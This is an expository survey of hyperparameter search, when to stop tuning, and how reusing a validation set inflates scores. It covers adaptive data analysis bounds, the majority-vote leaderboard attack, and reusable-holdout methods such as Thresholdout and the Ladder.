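Until about 2011, people did much of the tuning by hand. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) explains that people can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible, but that computer clusters and graphics processors had made many more trials practical. Over the next decade, software increasingly chose which configuration to try next, but users mostly still decided when to stop, usually by setting a limit in advance.

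### Three ways to search

Grid search tries every combination of the values that the developer has listed. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, give the example of tuning a decision tree with 100 values of one hyperparameter and 21 of another, which takes 2,100 trials. The number grows very quickly with more hyperparameters. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, worked with a network that had 32 hyperparameters, and trying even two values of each would have taken more than four billion trials. No trial uses the results of earlier ones. The search ends when the program has tried every combination, so the number of trials depends only on how finely the developer divided the ranges.

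Random search draws each configuration from the same ranges, independently of earlier results. It tends to do better than grid search because usually only a few hyperparameters matter much. With two hyperparameters, a grid of nine trials tests only three values of each, while nine random trials test nine values of each. Random search also has no set number of trials. Bergstra and Bengio count this as an advantage because a developer can stop at any time and still have a complete experiment, or add trials if more computers become available.

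They also give a formula that a developer could use to set the number of trials. If good configurations fill 1% of the search space, the chance that *T* random trials include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^*T*, which is 63% for 100 trials and 95% for 299. But the formula gives only the chance of trying a good configuration, and a worse one may still get a higher validation score.

Bayesian optimisation uses all the earlier results, in a loop that Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) describe in *Hyperparameter Optimization*. The program first tries some configurations, typically chosen at random, and records their scores. It then fits a *surrogate model*, which estimates the validation error of any untried configuration and the uncertainty of that estimate. It tries the configuration that looks most worthwhile, adds the result to the record, and refits the surrogate.

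A common measure of what is worthwhile is *expected improvement*. If the lowest error so far is *c*, and the surrogate predicts that a configuration's error *C* follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the expected improvement is

E[max(*c* − *C*, 0)] = (*c* − *m*) Φ(*z*) + *s* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − *m*)/*s*,

and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Suppose the lowest error so far is 20%. A configuration with a predicted error of 19.5% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points has an expected improvement of 0.50 points. One with a predicted error of 21% and a standard deviation of 3 points has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the program tries it first, although its predicted error is worse.

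This is adaptive reuse by a program, and the loop has no natural end. It runs until it uses up a preset budget or meets another condition the user has chosen. The user can also choose a commitment rule, such as returning the configuration with the best observed score or the one the surrogate predicts is best. Bischl and colleagues note that using the surrogate reduces the influence of noise on the choice.

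### What ends the search in practice

Bischl and colleagues call deciding when to end a search "a difficult practical challenge that is not readily solved" and describe four options.

The user can set a limit on running time before the search begins, based on practical needs and intuition. They report that this is done "nearly exclusively" in practice, although it is nearly impossible to know whether a given limit is enough. They suggest a rough guide of 50 or 100 trials per hyperparameter, which is 1,600 or 3,200 trials for 32 hyperparameters. This number doesn't depend on the validation data, so it is the same for a set of 100 examples as for one of 100,000.

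Another option is to stop once a model reaches a target level of performance. If the user sets the target too high, the search may never end. If many models score close to the target, one of them may reach it by luck, as in the earlier example of stopping at 83%.

A third possibility is to stop when the search has made no progress for some time. Bischl and colleagues doubt that this makes sense for most tuning methods, because a method that explores widely can go a long time without improvement and then find something much better. A lack of progress is also hard to interpret in random search. If the scores are independent draws with no ties, the chance that the *n*th trial is the best so far is 1/*n*, whatever the quality of the configurations. After 50 trials, there is a 50% chance that the next 50 will bring no new best score, so the number of trials since the last improvement doesn't show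 whether much better configurations remain to be found.

With Bayesian optimisation, the user can stop when no untried configuration has a large expected improvement. This works only if the surrogate model's predictions and uncertainty estimates are accurate, which Bischl and colleagues consider somewhat unlikely in large, complex search spaces. Researchers have since developed more formal stopping criteria of this kind. In practice, Bischl and colleagues recommend combining stopping conditions, with fairly lenient thresholds and an absolute limit on running time.

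People who tune by hand may follow similar rules without writing them down. Sauer and colleagues describe users who stop when they are satisfied with a score, or who give up after a certain amount of time. Bergstra and Bengio report that in 2007, Larochelle and colleagues tuned deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, by combining manual and grid search. Larochelle and colleagues used 102 trials on one dataset but only 13 on another, because they found a good result sooner.

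However, manual search often matched or beat random search with fewer trials. Larochelle and colleagues averaged 41 trials per dataset, against 128 in the random searches that Bergstra and Bengio ran for comparison. Random search found a better model on one of the eight datasets, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The trial counts make manual search look more efficient than it was, because the researchers brought experience from earlier datasets to later ones.

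### Why developers seldom state a rule

A budget is one more setting to choose. McLeod, Osborne and Roberts (2018), in *Optimization, fast and slow*, observe that most work on Bayesian optimisation fixes the number of trials or, less often, the amount of computation. They argue that a fixed budget suits researchers comparing methods over repeated runs but not practitioners, who need expert knowledge to choose enough trials to find the easy improvements without wasting computation on tiny gains.

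Stopping is also easy to reverse. Bischl and colleagues point out that many tuning programs can resume a finished search or use its results to start a new one. This is useful when a search stops too early, but it weakens any limit set in advance. A developer who runs 200 trials, dislikes the best score and runs another 200 has run a 400-trial search whose length depended on its results.

Developers may also disagree about what a stopping rule is for. Bischl and colleagues decide when to stop by weighing possible gains in performance against the resources more trials would use. Sauer and colleagues warn that searching for too long wastes resources and raises the risk of choosing a configuration that fits chance patterns in the validation data.

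These two reasons can justify very different limits. In the same ten minutes, one developer might train 500 small models and score each on 200 examples, while another trains 10 large models and scores each on 20,000. If every model is truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 8.6 percentage points too high in the first search and 0.4 points too high in the second. Small datasets often make trials fast and scores noisy, so a time limit can allow the most comparisons when the scores are least reliable.

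A stopping rule based on reliability needs an estimate of how noisy the scores are, which is hard to get from cross-validation. The folds share training data, so their scores are not independent, and averaging more of them reduces the variance more slowly than it would for independent scores. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004), Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula applied to the errors from a single run of cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the score's variance for every data distribution.

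The main step of the proof is short. Suppose there are *n* examples in folds of *m* examples each. Let σ² be the variance of the error on one example, ω the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance between errors in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation score is then

σ²/*n* + ω(*m* − 1)/*n* + γ(*n* − *m*)/*n*.

A statistician can estimate these three quantities by multiplying pairs of observed errors, but the expected value of each product also includes μ², the square of the unknown average error. An error multiplied by itself has expected value σ² + μ², and the other two kinds of pair give ω + μ² and γ + μ². The weights in the formula above add up to one, so an estimate that uses them is too large by μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to zero, and those could not give the correct variance. Bengio and Grandvalet also showed that more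 complicated functions of the errors do not solve the problem.

This makes it harder to justify a rule such as "stop when the gain is smaller than the standard error", although a biased estimate may still be good enough in practice. The result explains only part of why stopping rules are missing, because it does not apply to a fixed model scored on one separate validation set, where the usual standard error is available.

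Manual trials raise a more basic problem, because often nobody counts them. Sauer and colleagues argue that many users try different ways of preparing their data, such as replacing missing values with the mean or the median, without realising that this is tuning. They may think of new options along the way and later forget which ones they tried.

### What clinical trials do differently

Medical researchers often examine a trial's results before it ends so that they can stop if a treatment is clearly working. Each look adds a chance of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test it five times at equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Researchers have a well-developed way to limit this risk when stopping early.

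In *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (1983), Lan and DeMets proposed dividing the permitted chance of a false positive among the looks at a trial's data. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a function that sets how much of this total they may have used after collecting a given share of the planned information. The simplest function uses it at a steady rate. With a total of 5%, a first look after a quarter of the information has a 1.25% chance of a false positive, and a second look halfway through brings the cumulative chance to 2.5%. The researchers do not have to fix the number or timing of the looks in advance, provided they keep to the function.

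This works because a trial gathers data on new patients between looks. If a treatment leads early on only because the first patients happened to do well, later patients will tend to shrink the lead. Tuning reuses the same validation examples, so if a few odd ones raise a model's score, they will raise it every time, and more tuning runs will not correct the error.

The candidates also change, because a developer creates new configurations in response to earlier scores, whereas a clinical trial usually compares the same treatments throughout. A developer could still fix the number of comparisons and divide the permitted chance of a false positive among them, but a new model would then need a large lead. For 1,000 comparisons with a fixed baseline and a 5% total chance of a false positive, each comparison would be allowed 0.005%, which requires a lead of about 3.9 standard errors. With 1,000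 validation examples and two models near 80% accuracy whose errors are independent, that lead is about seven percentage points. Models that make similar mistakes would need a smaller lead, but adaptive reuse of the validation set would increase the required lead.

Medical trials and model tuning also have different purposes. A false positive in a trial can expose patients to a useless treatment. Replacing one model with an equally good one may do no harm, so a developer might reasonably accept many more false positives to find more real improvements. A developer who collected fresh validation examples between comparisons would be in a position more like the medical researchers'.

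### Making the size of a search visible

To show how results depend on the amount of searching, Bergstra and Bengio regrouped 256 random trials into smaller searches, such as 32 searches of eight trials each, and plotted the test accuracy of the winners for each search size. When several trials had similar validation scores, they averaged the test scores, weighting each by the probability that its configuration was really the best. They warn that with a small validation set, uncertainty about which model is best can exceed the uncertainty in measuring any one model's test performance.

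Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting *expected validation performance*, meaning the best validation score that a developer should expect from a given number of random trials. If a developer has run *B* trials and sorted their scores from lowest, *v*₁, to highest, *v*_*B*, the estimate for *n* trials is

Σᵢ *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*B*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)^*n*].

The term in brackets is the chance that the *i*th score is the highest of *n* draws from the list, with repeats allowed. Suppose four trials of method A score 77%, 78%, 79% and 80%, and four trials of method B score 66%, 74%, 80% and 84%.

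| Trials allowed | Expected best score, method A | Expected best score, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 82.3% |

Method A is better for someone who can run only one trial, and method B is better with two or more. Dodge and colleagues found published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with more or less computation.

The formula assumes independent trials, so it suits random search but not manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation. It also describes only the best validation score, so a developer could use it to judge whether another 100 trials are likely to raise that score, but not whether they would lead to a better model.

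Lones advises researchers who compare models to optimise each one to the same degree, but two methods given the same number of trials can still have unequal search spaces. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper and colleagues (2021) use the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where different choices about the search lead to contradictory conclusions. In one of their experiments, whether one training algorithm beat another depended on the range of values searched for a single hyperparameter. They propose accepting a conclusion only if no search within a stated budget could have supported the opposite one. This protects comparisons between algorithms, but it doesn't tell someone tuning a single model when to stop.

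With *preregistration*, researchers go further and record their plans before they see the results. Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted the practice from research that tests explanations, wrote a short template for predictive models, and studied how machine-learning researchers responded to it. Such a plan could include a limit on trials and a commitment rule. But others would struggle to check that a researcher had not explored a public dataset before registering, and an honest researcher may still need to change the plan when the first trials reveal a fault in the code.

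### What reporting checklists ask for

Conferences and journals now ask authors many questions about tuning, but the main checklists do not ask whether they had a stopping rule. The 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, came closest by asking for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. A year later, NAACL's next programme chairs helped write the *Responsible NLP Research checklist* for ACL Rolling Review, a review system used by several conferences in the field. It covers more subjects but has no explicit question about the number of runs. The 2026 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, concentrates on settings and computation. Two other checklists, both from 2024, cover scientific uses of machine learning: REFORMS for research in any science, and TRIPOD+AI for clinical prediction models.

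| Checklist | What authors have to report about tuning | Number of trials? | Stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL, 2021 | The exact number of runs, the range of each hyperparameter, how they chose values and how they selected among them | Yes | No |
| ACL Rolling Review, updated 2024 | How they searched and what they found, even in searches stopped early, and the computation used for all experiments | Not explicitly | No |
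| NeurIPS, 2026 | The hyperparameters and how they chose them, the computation per run and in total, and whether the project used more than the paper reports | No | No |
| REFORMS, 2024 | How they selected the reported models, and details of hyperparameter tuning | Not explicitly | No |
| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | All the steps in building the model, including any hyperparameter tuning | Not explicitly | No |

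Answers to some of these questions indirectly show part of the search. NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the full project needed more computation than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed experiments. ACL Rolling Review asks them to make clear whether a result is a maximum, an average or a single run, and suggests expected validation performance as a useful statistic. However, a total in computing hours can't be converted into a number of trials unless the authors also say how long each trial took. Both let authors answer "no" if they explain why.

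A reader who knows the number of trials can better estimate how much luck could have inflated the best score, at least if the list of settings was fixed in advance, but still can't tell why the search ended. One team might plan 200 trials and run them all, while another stops at 200 because its latest model has just beaten a published result. Both teams could give the same answers to every question about tuning in these checklists.

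## 2014 to 2016: proofs that adaptive reuse can defeat a holdout set

In 2014, computer scientists began to prove how inaccurate a holdout set's estimates can become when a developer bases each trial on earlier results. Their theorems cover every strategy for reusing the data, including deliberate attacks, so they describe the worst case rather than the usual one.

### Questions about a fixed sample

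*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) defined the problem now called *adaptive data analysis*. A data holder has a sample of *n* examples drawn independently from one source, and an analyst asks *k* questions about the source. Each question is a function that gives every possible example a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the function's average over the whole source. The data holder must estimate that average from the sample alone. The analyst may choose each question after seeing all the earlier answers.

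Tuning on a validation set fits this description. The developer is the analyst, and an ordinary validation set corresponds to a data holder who always reports the exact sample average. Each function is 1 on examples that a model labels correctly and 0 on the rest, so the correct answer is the model's true accuracy and the sample average is its validation score. The usual goal is for all *k* answers to be within some error α of the truth, with high probability, for any source and any analyst strategy.

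### The bound for questions fixed in advance

Suppose first that the analyst writes down all the questions before anyone draws the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample average for one question misses the truth by more than α to 2e^(−2*n*α²). The chance that at least one of *k* answers misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), which is 2*k* e^(−2*n*α²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for α gives

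α = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*) ).

With 10,000 examples, 1,000 questions and a 5% failure probability, α is 2.3 percentage points. It is 1.4 points for one question and only 3.0 points for a million. The bound also holds when the models make similar mistakes, because the union bound does not require independence.

Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that this reasoning fails once a model depends on earlier scores. Counting every question that might have come up, as in the earlier example of 20 adaptive trials, still gives a ceiling on the error. That ceiling is 18.7 points for 1,000 one-bit answers, such as "above or below 50%", but 68 points for 1,000 exact scores, which can each take 10,001 values, and that is too large to be useful.

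### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that makes a holdout score far too high. The setting is a competition in which entrants submit lists of predicted labels and see each list's score. A slightly stronger version, for labels that are either 0 or 1, works as follows.

1. Make *k* lists of labels by tossing a coin for every label.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
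3. Reverse every list that scored below 50%, turning its 0s into 1s and its 1s into 0s.
4. For each example, predict the label that most of the lists now give.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√*n*), or half a point with 10,000 examples. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors from its mean, so after step 3 the lists are right on about 50.4% of examples. On any one example, the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones by an average of *k*√(2/(π*n*)), and this margin has a standard deviation of about √*k*. The majority is therefore right with probability

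Φ( √(2*k*/(π*n*)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 1,000 lists this is Φ(0.252), or 60%. The gain of ten points is more than half of the 18.7-point ceiling for one-bit answers.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list, on the holdout set | Majority vote, on the holdout set | Majority vote, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
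| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The vote does no better than chance on new data because every list consists of coin tosses. Choosing the best list uses the luck in one score, while the vote combines a little luck from all of them. As long as the gain is small, it is about (1/π)√(*k*/*n*), so a hundred times as many submissions give ten times the gain. Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. Their vote therefore wastes half of the scores and reaches about 57% with 1,000 lists and 71% with 10,000, but the gain still grows as √(*k*/*n*).

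The attack needs only one adaptive step. The analyst can make all 1,000 random lists before submitting any of them, so the fixed-question bound applies and, with 95% probability, all their scores are within 2.3 points of the truth. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, and its score is ten points too high.

Rounding the scores offers little protection unless it is coarse. The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√*n*, which is one percentage point with 10,000 examples. Blum and Hardt report that the competition site Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final submission's public score was much better than chance, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

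### Why noise protects validity

Dwork and colleagues found a defence in research on privacy. A randomised procedure satisfies *differential privacy* if replacing any one example in the dataset changes the probability of every outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number. A looser version also allows a tiny additional change, δ. With ε = 0.01, an outcome that had a 10% chance before the replacement has at most about a 10.1% chance afterwards. A hospital that published statistics this way would reveal almost nothing about whether a particular patient was in its data.

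The same property limits overfitting, which occurs when the analyst's final question gives higher values to examples in the sample than to new ones. Suppose the data holder swaps one example in the sample for a new one from the same source. Under differential privacy, the distribution of answers hardly changes, so the analyst is about as likely to end up with any given final question as before, even though the new example is now in the sample and the old one is outside it. The final question can therefore favour examples in the sample only slightly, on average. The expected gap between the sample average and the true average is at most e^ε − 1, or about one percentage point when ε = 0.01.

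Jung, Ligett and colleagues credit this argument to Frank McSherry in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019). It covers only the average gap, which might be small even if the answers were occasionally very wrong. Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger "transfer theorem" that if the answers are differentially private and close to the sample averages, they are also close to the true averages with high probability. The theorem holds however the analyst chooses questions, because anything computed from private answers is also private.

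The simplest private method adds random normal noise to each score before reporting it. In the majority-vote attack on 10,000 examples, the scores of the random lists differ from 50% by about half a point. If the data holder adds noise with a standard deviation of one point, the analyst often reverses the wrong lists. The final vote's accuracy on the holdout set then falls from 60.0% to 54.5% with 1,000 lists, and from 78.8% to 63.9% with 10,000. The noise also makes every score less precise, and among 1,000 scores, the noise alone will probably put at least one more than three points off.

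### How the error grows with the number of questions

If an analyst gets exact sample averages as answers, answering *k* adaptive questions to within error α takes about *k*/α² examples in the worst case, as many as using a fresh sample for every question. Dwork and colleagues showed that noisy answers reduce this to about √*k*/α^2.5. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, improved it to √*k*/α² with a simpler proof.

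That remained the standard result for about a decade. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues reduced the requirement to about √*k*/α + 1/α² (*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*), which nearly matches the known lower limit. They checked their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step.

The older noise methods had to keep the total privacy loss, ε, about as small as the permitted error. Gribelyuk and colleagues allow a larger loss for most of the data and correct the errors this causes. They divide the sample into blocks and estimate each answer by a weighted average within each block. A noisy test compares the estimates from neighbouring blocks, and when two differ too much, the method adjusts the weights to bring them closer. The last block keeps equal weights throughout and serves as an anchor.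 Blocks nearer the anchor need fewer corrections, so they reveal less about their examples and stay reliable for longer.

The table omits constant factors, and the last two rows also omit logarithmic factors. The final column shows how much the error grows when an analyst with 10,000 examples asks 10,000 questions instead of 100.

| Questions and answers | Examples needed for error α | Error with *n* examples | Growth in error |
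|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, exact averages | log *k* / α² | √(log *k* / *n*) | 1.4 times |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | *k* / α² | √(*k*/*n*) | 10 times |
| Adaptive questions, noisy averages (2015) | √*k* / α² | *k*^(1/4) / √*n* | 3.2 times |
| Adaptive questions, corrected weights (2026) | √*k*/α + 1/α² | √*k*/*n* + 1/√*n* | 1.8 times |

Under the 2026 result, answering up to about *n* adaptive questions gives roughly the same error as answering one, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem does not give the size of those factors, so a developer cannot yet calculate a guarantee from it for a particular validation set.

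The number of times the analyst adapts also matters. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls an analysis *r*-round adaptive if the questions fall into *r* batches and the analyst fixes each batch before seeing any answers to that batch. A developer who runs five grid searches of 200 configurations, designing each grid after seeing the results of the last, has asked 1,000 questions in five rounds. With 10,000 validation examples, the developer could use a separate 2,000 for each round. The fixed-question bound would then apply within each round, and with 95% probability all 1,000 scores would be within 5.1 points of their true values.

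Dwork and colleagues achieved the same rate of growth, with about *r* log *k*/α² examples, using a method that does not require knowing where one round ends and the next begins. But a small number of rounds gives no such protection when the developer reuses the same examples and sees exact scores, since the majority-vote attack has only two rounds.

### What the guarantees are worth in practice

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this research has had "little impact on practice", largely because the constants in the bounds were so large that splitting the data worked better on all but enormous datasets. They found a new proof with smaller constants. In the proof, someone replaces the sample after the last answer with another that could have led to the same questions and answers. A method that is reliably accurate on its own sample must also be accurate on the replacement, so its answers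 must be close to the average over all such samples. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the true answer.

Even with these improvements, the guarantees are weak at ordinary dataset sizes. For 10,000 examples, 1,000 adaptive questions and a 5% failure probability, the formula for normal noise guarantees only that the answers are within about 53 percentage points of the truth. Guaranteeing an error of at most ten points would take about 270,000 examples. For the same guarantee, splitting the data into a fresh part for each question would take about 530,000 examples, while 1,000 questions fixed in advance would need only about 530. The actual errors may be much smaller than the guaranteed limits, but a developer who wants a proof for an adaptive search needs a very large dataset.

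Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that a data holder can get similar protection without adding specially designed noise. The data holder only has to answer each question from a small, fresh random subsample and allow only a few possible answers. In Blanc's method for estimating averages, the data holder draws examples at random, turns each one's value into a 0 or 1 vote, and reports the share of 1s. Each answer uses about *n*/√*k* examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

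With 10,000 examples and 1,000 questions, Blanc's method uses about 316 examples per question. For a model that is 80% accurate, the standard error of a score on 316 examples is 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 on all 10,000. The developer loses much of the precision that makes a large validation set useful for comparing similar models. But the method is easy to explain and apply, and each evaluation takes less compute.

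### What no method can do

Adding noise to the answers can only postpone the failure. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than *n*³ adaptive questions from *n* examples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about *n*², roughly as many as noisy answers can handle when the permitted error is a fixed small constant.

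Both results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe. The results also require examples with enough attributes that the number of possible examples grows faster than any power of *n*. Dwork and colleagues had shown that a data holder can answer almost exponentially many adaptive questions, but their method's running time is proportional to the number of possible examples. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^100 possible examples. A further result, which does not depend on one-way functions, shows that even unlimited computing power does not help when the data has far more attributes, on the order of *n*² in Steinke and Ullman's version.

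The proofs construct an analyst who knows the source exactly but doesn't know which examples are in the sample. This analyst uses a *fingerprinting code*, a tool for tracing pirated films. A studio puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that even if several customers mix their copies to make a pirated one, the studio can tell from the marks who took part. In the attack, the possible examples correspond to the customers, and those in the sample correspond to the pirates. Each question assigns a mark to every possible example, and the analyst gradually learns from the answers which examples are in the sample.

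The data holder could defeat this attack by looking at the marks on examples outside the sample, so the analyst encrypts each mark with a key that only the matching example contains. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about *n*² questions to identify one example, then removes it from later questions and repeats the process. Steinke and Ullman use a code that can identify nearly the whole sample in about *n*² questions in total. The analyst can then ask a question whose value is 1 on the identified examples and 0 elsewhere, so its sample average is close to 1 and its true average is close to 0.

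Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, asked whether a data holder could reach the *n*² limit without randomness, for example with a clever rounding rule. They proved, with ChatGPT's help, that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic method to err by more than ten percentage points within about *n* log *n* questions. The analyst lists every sample that would have produced the answers so far, and chooses each question so that any accurate answer eliminates a substantial share of the list. Against analysts with realistic computing power, a deterministic method can still accurately answer about *n*² questions if secure pseudorandom generators exist.

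These limits apply to a data holder who must answer every question accurately. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduced Thresholdout, which instead restricts how much the answers reveal, as does Blum and Hardt's Ladder.

### How an ordinary developer differs from the worst-case analyst

With 10,000 examples, *n*² is 100 million questions, so the impossibility results have little bearing on a developer who plans a few thousand trials. The majority-vote attack needs far fewer questions, but it depends on behaviour that would be unusual in ordinary tuning. Its random lists are unrelated to the task and differ from each other on about half of the examples, so each score gives a little separate information about the hidden labels. Models trained on the same data mostly fail on the same examples, so each new score reveals much less. A developer also usually drops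 a configuration that scores badly, whereas the attacker uses even bad scores to build the final prediction.

Some common practices resemble the attack. A developer may keep every model that scores above some level on the validation set, combine their predictions by vote, and report the combined score on the same examples. If the models were useless and made unrelated errors, this would be Blum and Hardt's original attack. With properly trained models, voting can bring a real improvement, but the validation score combines that improvement with any gain from selecting models that did well on those examples by chance.

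A stopping rule based on the worst case would be too strict for most searches. To keep the possible gain from the majority-vote attack under one percentage point with 10,000 validation examples, a developer would have to stop after about ten trials, far fewer than the 50 or 100 trials per hyperparameter that Bischl and colleagues suggest. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, observe that researchers have reused benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting, so the number of trials alone is a poor guide to how much a search has overfit.

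## 2015 to 2021: methods that make a holdout set reusable

Two methods from 2015, Thresholdout and the Ladder, make a holdout set last longer by limiting what it reveals to a developer tuning a model. Thresholdout shows when the training data gave a misleading estimate, and the Ladder shows when a model has clearly beaten the best so far. This may be enough, since a developer can often manage without an accurate answer to every question.

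### Thresholdout, step by step

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes Thresholdout, a method that gives a developer full access to a training set but access to the holdout set only through a program. The developer asks the program for the true average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. Whoever runs the program chooses a threshold *T*, a noise scale σ and a budget *B*.

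1. The program adds random noise to *T* to get a working threshold.
2. The developer submits a question. If the budget has run out, the program refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise, the program calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set. It compares the gap between them with the working threshold plus fresh noise.
4. If the gap is no larger, the developer receives the training average, and the budget stays the same.
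5. If the gap is larger, the developer receives the holdout average plus noise. The program subtracts one from the budget and draws a new working threshold.

The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 2σ for the working threshold, 4σ for each comparison and σ for a released holdout average.

In step 4, the developer learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees with the training average, which they could have calculated themselves. Without noise in the comparison, they could submit many slightly different questions, find where the answer switches, and work out the holdout average from that. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which protects them from overfitting.

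### A budget that measures information

Thresholdout's budget counts the times it has to correct the developer, whereas most tuning budgets count trials, hours or money. It counts corrections because those answers reveal the most about the holdout set. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of corrections grows no faster than the square of that size. The budget therefore serves as a rule for when to stop using the holdout set. A University of Pennsylvania press release, *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015), suggested that the method could warn users when they were exhausting a dataset's validity.

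Keeping corrections rare limits how many different models a developer can reach, which lowers the ceiling on the error. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 models to a pass/fail test on 10,000 examples. If any pattern of passes and failures is possible, the developer can reach up to 2^1000 models, and the ceiling is 18.7 percentage points, as calculated earlier. If access ends at the fifth failure, the developer can reach only about eight trillion, and the ceiling falls to 4.1 points. SparseValidate, a companion method in the same paper, relies on this kind of count and needs no noise.

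When the budget runs out, the developer can no longer use the holdout set but can continue the search on other data, and still needs a commitment rule to choose the final model.

Thresholdout can also use up its budget quickly when models fit their training data closely. Almost every version of a one-neighbour classifier would use a unit of budget, because the classifier makes no errors on its training set. But the guarantee also holds if the estimates come from any other source instead of the training set. A developer could tune on an ordinary validation set and use Thresholdout to check those scores against a second holdout set.

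### The experiment on data with no signal

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues give a shorter account of the method and its main experiment in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data.

The simulated analyst measures each variable's correlation with the label on the training and holdout sets. It keeps the variables whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 (one standard error) in size. It then picks the *k* variables with the strongest training correlations, multiplies each by the sign of its correlation, and predicts the label from the sign of their sum.

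With 500 variables and an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's accuracy averaged more than 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but was 50% on new data. Chance fully explains the difference. About 500 of the 10,000 useless variables should pass both checks by luck, with an average holdout correlation of about 1.5 standard errors, and adding up 500 such variables gives an apparent accuracy of 63%.

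Dwork and colleagues then repeated the experiment using Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. A useless variable's correlations on the training and holdout sets typically differ by only about 0.014, so the program nearly always returns the training value, and the holdout set has little influence on which variables the analyst selects. The finished classifier should be about 70% accurate on the training set and 50% on the holdout set. That gap far exceeds the threshold, so the program returns a noisy holdout score. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) reports that this score is close to 50%.

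In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, enough for an ideal classifier to reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the method had not hidden the real relationships between the variables and the label.

These experiments show that the method can work, but they do not test its guarantee. Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold than their proof requires, and normal noise, which the proof does not cover. They say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. For 1,000 answers to be within ten points of the truth with 95% probability, the theorem, taken literally, requires about 1.7 million holdout examples for each unit of budget, over three times the 530,000 needed to give every question fresh data.

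### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. The organiser chooses a step size, η. If a submission beats the entrant's published best score by more than η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it shows the old score again, so the entrant doesn't learn whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

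The Ladder tries to keep only the best score accurate. Blum and Hardt define the *leaderboard error* as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best score and the true performance of the best submission so far. For *k* submissions and *n* examples, they prove that a well-chosen step keeps this error to about

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

No method can guarantee an error below about √(log *k* / *n*), even when entrants choose all their submissions in advance. With exact scores, the majority-vote attack can produce an error of about √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*.

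The proof works because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times. A short list of which submissions raised the score, and to what level, is therefore a complete record of the leaderboard, and the union bound can cover every possible list. Reducing η makes the published score more precise but allows more entries on the list, and the cube root comes from balancing these two effects.

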